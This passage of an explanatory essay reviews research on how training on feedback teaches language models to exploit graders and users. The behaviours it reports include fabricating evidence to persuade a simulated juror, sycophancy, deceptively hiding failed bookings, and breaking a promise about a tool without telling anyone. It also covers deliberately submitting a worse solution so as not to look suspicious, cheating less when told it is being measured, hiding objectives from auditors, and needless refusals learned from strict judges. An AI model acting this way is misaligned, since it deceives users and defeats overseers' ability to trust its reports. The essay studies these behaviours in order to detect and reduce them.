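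These experiments date from November 2024 and used models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The simulated world was also harsh, since the booking tool always failed and users who took harmful advice tended to enjoy the result. The percentages therefore don't show how often current products manipulate anyone. The experiments do show that a small minority of exploitable users can be enough to teach a policy to exploit them, and that good behaviour with the majority can hide the exploitation.

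### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training. These did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data. But the models scored better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

The tests were poor at detecting misbehavior. Training on feedback from gameable users often left the scores unchanged, and the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the starting model. A policy that misbehaves only in response to a particular cue will pass a test that never presents the cue. Williams and colleagues compare this to a *backdoor*, like the sleeper agent's trigger, except that this one came from training on ordinary feedback.

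The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before the policy trained on them. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written list of principles, a five-point scale, and training the policy away from the rejected conversations. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the policy began to talk customers out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this subtler tactic, even though it had access to the error messages and its instructions described hiding an error as deception. In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognised most of the harm, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline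 cases the filter let through.

Both failures follow from leaving the reward unchanged. The users still preferred the harmful answers, so the policy earned the most reward by giving whatever version of those answers the filter accepted.

### Training against neutral and stubborn listeners

Nearly two years later, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, varied how hard the evaluator was to persuade. Their games use records of trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. The policy plays the prosecutor, receiving a list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror. A larger language model plays the juror and gives its probability of guilt after each turn. The policy's reward is the rise in this probability from start to finish, plus a small bonus for using the right format. A neutral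 juror starts at 0.5, while a stubborn one starts at 0.1 and has instructions to demand overwhelming proof.

Before training, a policy with four billion parameters raised the stubborn juror's probability of guilt by 0.49 on average. After 100 training steps, the average increase was 0.86, which brought the probability to about 0.96. For a policy twice the size, the average increase grew from 0.37 to 0.86. Fabrications against stubborn jurors rose from about one per game to more than six. The policy was instructed, as prosecutor, to be honest about what it presented, but in a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained policy produced a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub, neither of which was in the evidence.

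The juror had no defence against false evidence, because its instructions warned that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but stated that any evidence presented was true. The instructions also told it to update its beliefs by the rules of probability, but a listener who did so and knew the prosecutor's strategy, like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, would have stayed at 0.1 on average. The policy gained its reward by breaking the rule that evidence must be true.

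After training, the smaller policy used false information in 73% of games against neutral jurors and in nearly all games against stubborn ones. Wei and colleagues trained a separate policy for each type of juror. The difference therefore shows that training adapted each policy to its own evaluator, but not that a single prosecutor recognised during a conversation which type of juror it was facing.

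The two training runs also offered different rewards. A neutral juror's probability can rise by at most 0.5 and a stubborn juror's by at most 0.9, and the policy has more to gain from inventing evidence when the juror discounts weak arguments. The policy also didn't have to work out which juror it was facing, because the prosecutor's instructions stated the juror's starting probability. Researchers could test whether a policy can recognise different jurors by training it against a mixture of them, removing the starting probability from its instructions, and checking whether it fabricates more after a sceptical reply.

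Wei and colleagues also analysed which tactics were rewarded across 8,800 games, adjusting for the strength of each case and for the model and instructions used. Distorting evidence, inventing it and dictating the juror's conclusion were among the tactics most strongly associated with a high final probability of guilt, but so were some legitimate tactics, including plain logical argument. Both kinds of tactic were rewarded, and training strengthened the illegitimate ones most. The increase in fabrication carried over to two tasks outside the training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice, which is consistent with a general habit.

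### Whether the policy recognised its fabrications

A false claim can be a lie or a mistake. To tell which, Wei and colleagues extracted fabricated claims from games played at the start, middle and end of training, then asked the policy from each stage whether each claim was true. In one version, the policy saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, the policy was still playing the prosecutor and had to truthfully answer a question from a judge who interrupted the trial.

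Claims from late in training were the easiest to recognise as false, which suggests that the fabrications became more blatant. But as training went on, the policy became worse at recognising any given set of claims as false, and it made more errors in the role of prosecutor than outside it. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications were deliberate deception and others were hallucinations, in which the model fails to notice that it has made something up.

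This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every claim in the test was false. If training made the policy more likely to call any claim true, errors would rise in the same way, even if the policy could still tell real evidence from invented evidence as well as before. The higher error rate in the prosecutor role is also ambiguous, since a policy that habitually defends its case might confirm a claim it could otherwise identify as false. Including an equal number of true claims would have distinguished a reduced ability to recognize false claims from a bias towards answering "true".

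A later experiment in the same study did mix true and false statements. Wei and colleagues trained the policy to tell fabrications from real evidence while it continued to learn persuasion. It became almost perfect at identifying fabrications but kept using illegitimate tactics about as often as before. Ignorance was therefore not the main obstacle to honesty, at least once the policy could identify fabrications.

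### Penalising illegitimate tactics

Instructions alone had a small and temporary effect on the prosecutor. Before any persuasion training, a list of permitted and forbidden tactics reduced forbidden tactics per game by 6% for the smaller policy and 14% for the larger one. Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned the policies on examples of honest persuasion written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, which reduced the number further. The forbidden tactics returned once training rewarded persuasion. The policy sometimes correctly identified prohibited tactics in its reasoning and still used them in its speech to the juror.

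Changing the reward worked better. A language model checked each game for 11 forbidden tactics and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one it found. Three tactics therefore lowered the reward by 0.9, the largest possible gain from a stubborn juror. Together with the list of rules, the penalty reduced the number of forbidden tactics by more than half. Adding the examples from GPT-5.4-mini increased the reduction to 72% for the smaller policy and 61% for the larger one.

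The penalty also limited how persuasive the policies became. With the rules and the penalty but no examples, their effect on the stubborn juror grew by only about a quarter, whereas the original training had increased the smaller policy's effect by three quarters. The penalty reduced coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what to conclude, more than it reduced distortions of fact. The checker can recognize coercion from the wording, but has to compare a claim with the evidence to detect a distortion.

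The same checking model supplied the penalty and measured the improvement, so the policies could have learned to avoid detection, as the booking policy had done with its filter. Wei and colleagues had people review the checker's verdicts on 30 games. Half of the checkpoints involved had been trained with the penalty. The reviewers agreed with 95% of the verdicts. This is reassuring, although they saw the checker's answers before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement.

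### How training amplifies agreement

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to endorse a user's view even when the view is wrong. It is easy to test by asking a question with and without the user's opinion attached. But a policy that agrees with whatever the prompt asserts can give different answers to different users, even though it applies the same rule to everyone and needs no model of who they are.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training strengthens this tendency. Take a prompt that expresses a false belief, and let p be the probability that the starting policy agrees with it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward / β) over answers that agree, and m₀ the same average over answers that correct the user, where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. At the optimum, training changes the probability of agreement by

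p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀).

Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If m₁ is 2, m₀ is 1 and the policy initially agrees 20% of the time, it ends up agreeing 33% of the time. If it starts at 1%, it ends at about 2%. A policy that already gives the factual answer almost every time therefore changes little, even under the same biased reward.

Strong optimisation can also reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while 95% of agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, have a reward of 4. Corrections have the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.2. With β at 2, m₁ is 1.32 and m₀ is 1.65, so training reduces agreement. With β at 1, m₁ is 3.68 and m₀ is 2.72, so training increases it. A developer could therefore see sycophancy fall in a cautious first run and then rise with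 further training.

The gap between m₁ and m₀ comes from comparisons in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. A rater may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because the rater has the same false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared false beliefs have a stronger effect when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, as users do. A paid rater who judges someone else's prompt is less likely to share its mistake. If they are right, feedback from users should produce more sycophantic policies than feedback from independent raters, but they did not test this.

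They measured how often existing reward models favour agreement. For each question that included a mistaken suggestion from the user, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had a policy write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, the one they kept was sycophantic more often on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others.

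Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is β × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if m₀ is larger. In the example with m₁ at 2 and m₀ at 1, the penalty is 0.35 when β is 0.5. They did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite earlier experiments in which penalising agreement reduced sycophancy. The method also needs a detector for agreement, and a policy may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

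### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users' feedback had contributed to this behaviour. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

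OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the causes. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with newer data and changes to how memory was used. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

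OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the sycophancy. The company had given the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one, with good results. But this comparison relied partly on the same kind of approval that the update had trained the model to win, so it could hardly reveal that the approval had become misleading. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the users' positive response and released the update.

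The case confirms that users' approval can mislead a developer at full scale, but it is much weaker evidence that the model targeted particular people. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison of how the model treated users who rewarded agreement and those who didn't. It reported that stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that they did so broadly. A general habit of pleasing people would fit the published facts as well as targeting would.

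OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when user comparisons look good. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which requires feedback from after the conversation ends.

### Feedback after the outcome

Liang and colleagues, from the Princeton group that wrote *Machine Bullshit*, propose asking evaluators to rate advice only after they have seen its results. A shopper who rates an assistant at the end of a chat about televisions is partly rating a prediction about the product, and the assistant can make that prediction too favorable. If the shopper gives the rating after the television arrives, a false promise about its resolution no longer improves the rating.

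Waiting for real consequences is slow, and deliberately exposing people to bad ones would be unethical, so Liang and colleagues use a language model to simulate the consequences. The simulated shopper talks to the assistant and makes a choice, and a second step determines whether the chosen product meets the shopper's needs. The evaluator compares the assistants only after both steps. The second step doesn't use the conversation, so an exaggerated claim can't make the product look better. Liang and colleagues argue that this protection holds even if the simulator is sometimes wrong. That seems too optimistic, because the assistant still influences the choice and could learn to recommend whatever products the simulator overrates.

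In the shopping experiments, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. Training on ratings given after the outcome raised both. Language models supplied the ratings for both kinds of training. The researchers then tested the two trained assistants on 200 people, half using each one. Participants rated the service after making their decision. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirements, and everyone rated the service again.

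| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both assistants until they found out what they had bought, so the first row would have given a developer no reason to prefer either. The study didn't include the model from before training, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from immediate ratings making the model worse and how much from the alternative making it better. It does provide evidence, missing from most of this work, that real people failed to notice the difference at the moment when products usually ask for a rating.

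The method suits users better than paid raters, because users experience the result and can report on it later, while someone has to supply or simulate the result for raters. But even users see only the outcomes of the options they chose. In the human study, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the assistant had wrongly talked out of a good purchase could not find out. A policy like the one that discouraged customers from booking could therefore keep its good ratings, unless the feedback also covered the options customers had turned down.

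## Testing whether the model acts on beliefs about its grader

A chatbot that encourages only the users who like red may have learned only two habits and a cue for switching between them. If a policy acts on beliefs about its grader, changing those beliefs should change its answers, even in ways that training never rewarded.

### What a policy learns from a judge

Habits alone can produce large and strange effects, which Yue and Vance (2026) measured in 814 training runs in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They trained two small policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions from memory. The grader gave 1 for an answer it accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 questions for training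 and about 750 others for testing. The graders included an answer key, five language models of about the policies' size, a much stronger model, and artificial graders whose errors Yue and Vance chose.

Policies trained on verdicts about single answers learned little about their judge that applied to new questions. A lenient judge accepts some wrong answers, and the policy memorises those answers question by question. On training questions, judges accepted wrong answers from the policy trained on their verdicts 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, so there was no pattern to learn. After training, it accepted 83 to 85% of its policy's wrong answers to the training questions but 35 to 36% of those to new ones, about the rate expected by chance.

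Accurate verdicts had little further effect. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained one, which sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained when too few agreed. The policy trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than the untrained one on a 100-point scale, though it should have scored higher if it had learned which of its answers to trust. Yue and Vance estimate that a grader's knowledge corrects about one new answer in a hundred.

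The judge's verdicts on one kind of question carried over very well to unseen questions of the same kind. Before training with a strict judge, the Llama model named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples. After 120 training steps, it replied "I don't know". None of the questions about former states appeared in training, yet the model gave this reply for 98% of the 187 former states whose capitals it had known, including Yugoslavia and Austria-Hungary, while still being able to name the capital of Kazakhstan.

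The cause was 17 of the 750 training questions, which asked for the capital of a former state. Llama got twelve of them right, but the judge rejected eleven of those twelve answers. The judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being correct for the Roman Republic, but the researchers had set it to accept only answers it rated above 98%, in order to teach the policy to abstain.

### Twelve edited verdicts

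To confirm that these verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed record of another judge's rejections. They then edited only the record's verdicts on the twelve correct answers.

| Verdicts on the twelve correct answers | Former-state capitals Llama refuses | Former-state capitals Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted | 31% | 15% |
| Four rejected | 85% | 41% |
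| All rejected | 97% | 76% |

The policies kept answering questions about present-day capitals throughout. With a more lenient record, which had as many accepted answers as the answer key, rejecting the twelve raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%.

The policies' mistakes suggest that they were not predicting their judges. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states, but the policy it trained refused to answer 89% of the time for former states and 5% for present-day states. Across the four judges in this comparison, Llama refused to give 62 to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. A policy with an accurate model of its judge would have answered those questions and earned the full point.

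A simple rule for each category explains the pattern better. The strict judges accepted 13 to 45% of correct answers about former states and 54 to 92% of those about present-day states. Answering scores better than refusing, on average, when the chance of acceptance is above 50%. If a policy can tell the two categories apart but can't predict individual verdicts, its best response is to refuse every question about a former state and answer every question about a present-day one. Ordinary reinforcement leads to this rule even if the policy has no beliefs about a grader.

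When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so it still had the information. The usual measurements didn't reveal the problem, because policies trained with equally strict random rejections overall refused about as many questions they could answer. Answer style also carried over to new questions, and in all eight runs, training with a grader that rewarded long answers made those answers longer.

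These policies were small and trained only briefly, and their prompt never mentioned a grader. The experiment therefore shows how much habits can explain, but not whether a more capable model has only habits after much longer training on tasks full of clues about grading.

### Changing the belief

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) describes a test that gives a model a false belief about its grader and checks whether the model acts on that belief. The team was from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

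The most obvious test is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may not believe the statement, or may recognise that it is being tested. When a prompt described a grader and users who preferred different coding styles, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the users preferred. A model devoted to users would do that, but so would a reward-seeking model that expected the real grader to reward loyalty to users.

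Højmark and colleagues instead continue the model's training on about 4,600 invented documents per belief, such as style guides, meeting transcripts and training manuals, all written as if the belief were true. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI system acting on that information, because the model could then imitate the example.

The preferences are about programming style. To build a list in Python, for example, a programmer can write a compact expression called a list comprehension or add the items one at a time in a for-loop. Neither is inherently more correct, so a model has little reason to choose one over the other except to match someone's preference.

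Teaching the model only that the grader rewards comprehensions is not enough, because the model may conclude that users like them too and write them for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. In their early experiments, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions and reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law. The final method therefore adds a second party who wants the opposite. This is either the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, the drafters of a fictional EU regulation.

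### The grader gap

The researchers train two copies of the model with the preferences swapped. Let G be the grader, D the other party and f a feature such as comprehensions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account for OpenAI's alignment blog, define the gap as

grader gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D prefers not-f − rate of f when G prefers not-f and D prefers f.

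Suppose the first copy believes that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and it writes comprehensions in 70% of its programs. The second copy believes the reverse and writes comprehensions in 40%. The grader gap is 30 points. A model with a fixed preference for comprehensions might write them 90% of the time in both cases, for a gap of zero. If the model follows users' preferences instead, the first copy might write comprehensions 35% of the time and the second 75%, for a gap of −40 points.

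Gaps in percentage points shrink when a rate is close to 0 or 100%, so the researchers also measure gaps in log-odds, log(rate / (1 − rate)). In the example, the gap is log(0.7 / 0.3) − log(0.4 / 0.6), or about 1.25. A 9-point rise from 90% to 99% is 2.4 on this scale, while one from 50% to 59% is only 0.36.

A large gap indicates reward-seeking, which is different from reward hacking. A policy that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" hacks its reward, but it may do so out of habit, without representing a grader. A reward-seeking policy with an excellent grader may never hack its reward, because the grader rewards good work. Its behaviour becomes a problem when the grader is wrong, or when the policy believes that nobody is grading.

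### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed only at capabilities, and the checkpoints had no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions, and ran the copies on 14 coding tests.

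The average gap in the grader's favour rose from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the other party was the users, the leadership or the EU. The estimated probability of a real rise was 1.000 for all three. The gap changed little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, so later checkpoints had not simply become more obedient to any authority they read about.

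The rise was large and nearly steady on short Python problems and on a task that tempts the model to break a promise. On two other tests, one based on realistic programming exercises, the results were mixed, and some gaps shrank slightly. The researchers don't know why, but they mention one possibility, that models may recall the invented documents less often in those settings.

### Honesty while the grader rewards it

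Højmark and colleagues next replaced coding style with a more important choice, between honesty and finishing the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but its coding task then turns out to be impossible without that tool.

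| What the documents describe | Early checkpoint breaks its promise | Late checkpoint breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that its answers usually count as correct when the tests pass. It made the promise, used the tool and told no one. The researchers picked this example for its clarity. The same pattern appeared on a second task, in which the model has to falsify a regulatory report to avoid a bad outcome.

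The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing added almost nothing. The effect came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. This is consistent with the model already expecting its grader to care only about the finished task. But Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents may also have drawn attention to honesty in general, because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest.

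The 9% figure also shows how ordinary honesty tests can mislead. During training, the model's honesty became much more dependent on what it believed the grader wanted. A developer who saw only the second row would conclude that honesty had improved, because the late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one.

### Models with known loyalties

Nobody knows in advance whom o3 is trying to please, so the researchers checked the method on models where they knew the answer. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users was 81 points on the choice between comprehensions and loops.

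The results were less clear for the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the tests, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the trained loyalty to users was the weakest of the three. Training did move the gap towards users, which supports their explanation. But tests biased towards the grader would give the same result, so the method is more trustworthy for comparing two versions of a model than for deciding whom a single version prefers to please.

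The most convincing check used models trained outside the team. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks that they could pass by editing the test files, and both had learned to do so. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately noticed that the training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b.

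A habit of editing test files is unrelated to how a program builds a list, and the invented documents never mentioned the trick, so the training must have changed something more general about how the model responds to a grader's wishes. This is good evidence for the third level of play, acting on beliefs about the evaluator, at least in a model that had been rewarded heavily for cheating.

### Objections to the test

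Later checkpoints might be better at absorbing and recalling the documents, which would enlarge any preference a checkpoint already had. The steady results for pairs without the grader don't fully rule out this explanation, because those gaps started small and would still be small after being enlarged. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning, and concluded that none accounts for the rise. If better recall did explain part of the rise, the early checkpoint would have been more reward-seeking than it looked.

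Another objection is that models may associate the word "grader" with school. Their training text includes many students who write what an examiner wants to read, and a coding exercise resembles homework. A model told that a grader likes single quotation marks might use them to please the grader, as a student would, without connecting the word to its own training. This could explain why gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader's preference before anyone taught it to cheat.

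Pretraining is a poor explanation of the *rise*, though, because the early and late checkpoints of o3 share the same pretraining and were given the same kinds of documents. Reinforcement learning may well have strengthened an idea that came from stories about school. The result would still be reward-seeking, which is defined by what the model does with its belief, not by where the concept came from. Documents about the preferences of school examiners or programming contest judges would be a better control than EU law, because these people evaluate work but have no part in training the model. If the gap for them rose as much as the gap for the grader, the model would have learned to please examiners of any kind.

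The method's designers acknowledge its limits. They had to adjust the recipe and the documents many times before the method gave reliable results, so a gap of zero on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to plant the belief. The trend comes from one training run. More capable models may also notice that a belief has been planted. The gap also can't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to another goal.

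### A model that believed in fictional biases

An earlier experiment shows what a reward-seeking model looks like, because the researchers built one deliberately. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues made up 52 flaws and attributed them to the reward models that AI companies use. The flaws included giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented the flaws as discoveries by a team at Oxford. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws and left the other five out of this training.

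The 47 rewarded behaviours are not evidence that the model acts on beliefs about its grader, since a policy with 47 separate habits would show them too. The other five are informative because the model began to use them as well, although it had only read that reward models score them highly. One of the five was ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself.

A second test introduced flaws that the model had never read about. The prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, even where the blocks serve no purpose. When asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a code block. To check that the model wasn't copying any bias it read about, Marks and colleagues also used articles about the biases of four other groups, including mathematicians and academic reviewers.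 They scored the model by the difference between how often it followed the reward models' biases and how often it followed the other groups' biases. The score was close to zero before the model was rewarded for exploiting flaws and rose throughout that training.

Academic reviewers also judge other people's work, so this comparison partly answers the objection about schooling, at least for this model. In another check, the researchers kept the rewards but left out the documents. The model then exploited far fewer of the flaws it had not practised, which shows that its beliefs caused much of the effect.

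The set-up is artificial because real training data rarely states a grader's flaws so plainly, and the model did not have to discover them. But published research describes real flaws in reward models, and language models are trained on that research. The experiment shows that a model rewarded for exploiting some known flaws can go on to exploit others.

The model also hid what it was doing. One of the 52 fictions was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to being influenced by such flaws, and the researchers rewarded the model for acting on this belief. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded, one of them after 90 minutes of work by a single researcher. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed after more than 70 hours of combined work.

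### Written reasoning as evidence

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, and some write openly about graders. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. The model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This behavior is hard to explain as a blind habit. The evaluator METR concluded in August 2026 that the main goal of agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be learning how it was scored.

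A model's reasoning about its grader is a useful clue to whether it acts on beliefs about the grader, but a poor measure of it. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts they acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it. A model may also think about its grader and then ignore what the grader wants. The researchers use the word *metagaming* for reasoning about oversight that goes beyond the task as described, and they stress that a model can show either metagaming or reward-seeking without the other.

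*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes experiments in which the prompt asks for a number, and a field beside the instruction hints that a different kind of number would earn a reward. A late o3 checkpoint often followed the hint, even when it was written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, which the checkpoint decoded step by step. Some of this behaviour may have occurred because a conspicuous hint can look like part of the puzzle. But the model stopped following the hint when the researchers renamed the field "cost" or "loss", and over the course of training it increasingly followed fields named "score" or "grade". This comparison is informative whatever the model wrote, because only the meaning of the hint had changed.

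The model's written reasoning was much harder to interpret. The model was told that a person would read its reasoning if it disobeyed the instruction, but it sometimes decided that the threat was a bluff and followed the hint anyway. A commenter argued that only a model that cares about its score on the current task would disobey so openly, since one with long-term plans would behave well under threat of review. The experimenter replied that the model often convinces itself that it won't be caught or that its developers want it to be cunning, so its openness is weak evidence about its goals. The reply is convincing, because a model that expects no penalty has little reason to hide its aims, whatever they are.

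Reasoning can also be an excuse for behaviour that has another cause. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a written set of principles, one of which was to avoid harm. They then rewarded both this version and the original model for answering dangerous requests rewritten as maths problems. After this, the two gave harmful answers about equally often. But the version trained on principles argued that its rules did not apply before 92% of its harmful answers, for instance because a home-made knife is only a small weapon, while the original model argued this way before 34% of its own.

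The same reward had produced the same behaviour with different justifications, so the principles shaped what the model wrote about its conduct far more than the conduct itself. A policy that writes "the grader will want this" could also be explaining a habit in terms it learned elsewhere. Researchers can test whether the belief drives the behaviour by changing the belief, as the contrastive method does, or by examining the model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. These signs of awareness do not by themselves show that the model was seeking reward.

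### When some of the newest models cheat less

In December 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models cheat far less often than rival models. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, asks whether this is the end of reward hacking. The figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on December 1. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test, which runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude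 Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of cases, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

The difference between the top and bottom of this list is too large to be an accident, but differences among the leaders may not mean much. If each scenario has one variant, a model completes 125 runs, so 0.8% is one run and 4.1% is about five. The test also counts several kinds of misconduct. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. This is misconduct, but a careless agent that wasn't thinking about a grader might do the same.

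In July, however, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute had caught all five leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The two tests used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much models improved in between.

Less cheating is good whatever the cause, because cheating does damage. But it is weak evidence about reward-seeking. Developers now look for cheating and penalise it, so a policy may cheat less either because it has come to value honest work or because it expects its grader to punish cheating. The late o3 checkpoint, for example, broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

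An informal experiment with a leading model gives some reason for caution. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat and added one line to the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

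The new model cheats less with or without the line, but its behaviour depends much more on whether it has been told that someone is measuring it. The experiment took only a couple of days, this comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Belief transfer is possible here too, because a model that reads about a behaviour benchmark may infer that its developers want good behaviour and comply for their sake. Whatever the motive, a model can cheat far less on a test it recognises than in ordinary work.

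Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of peralice's other test environments. But on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, it moved work out of the part of the program that the grader timed, and it tuned its solution to the examples in the test. In some runs that looked honest at first, the model claimed to use different numbers from the ones in its code. A count of blatant cheating, such as editing a test file, would miss these subtler behaviors.

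Højmark and colleagues' published results cover o3 checkpoints, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, none of which is among Gray Swan's highest-ranked models. The contrastive method requires training the model further, so only developers, or partners they give access to, can apply it to closed models. They could train two copies of Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, one to believe that the grader penalises cheating and the other to believe that it does not, with users objecting to cheating in one case and indifferent to it in the other, and compare how often each copy cheats.

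## How the game changes when the evaluator adapts

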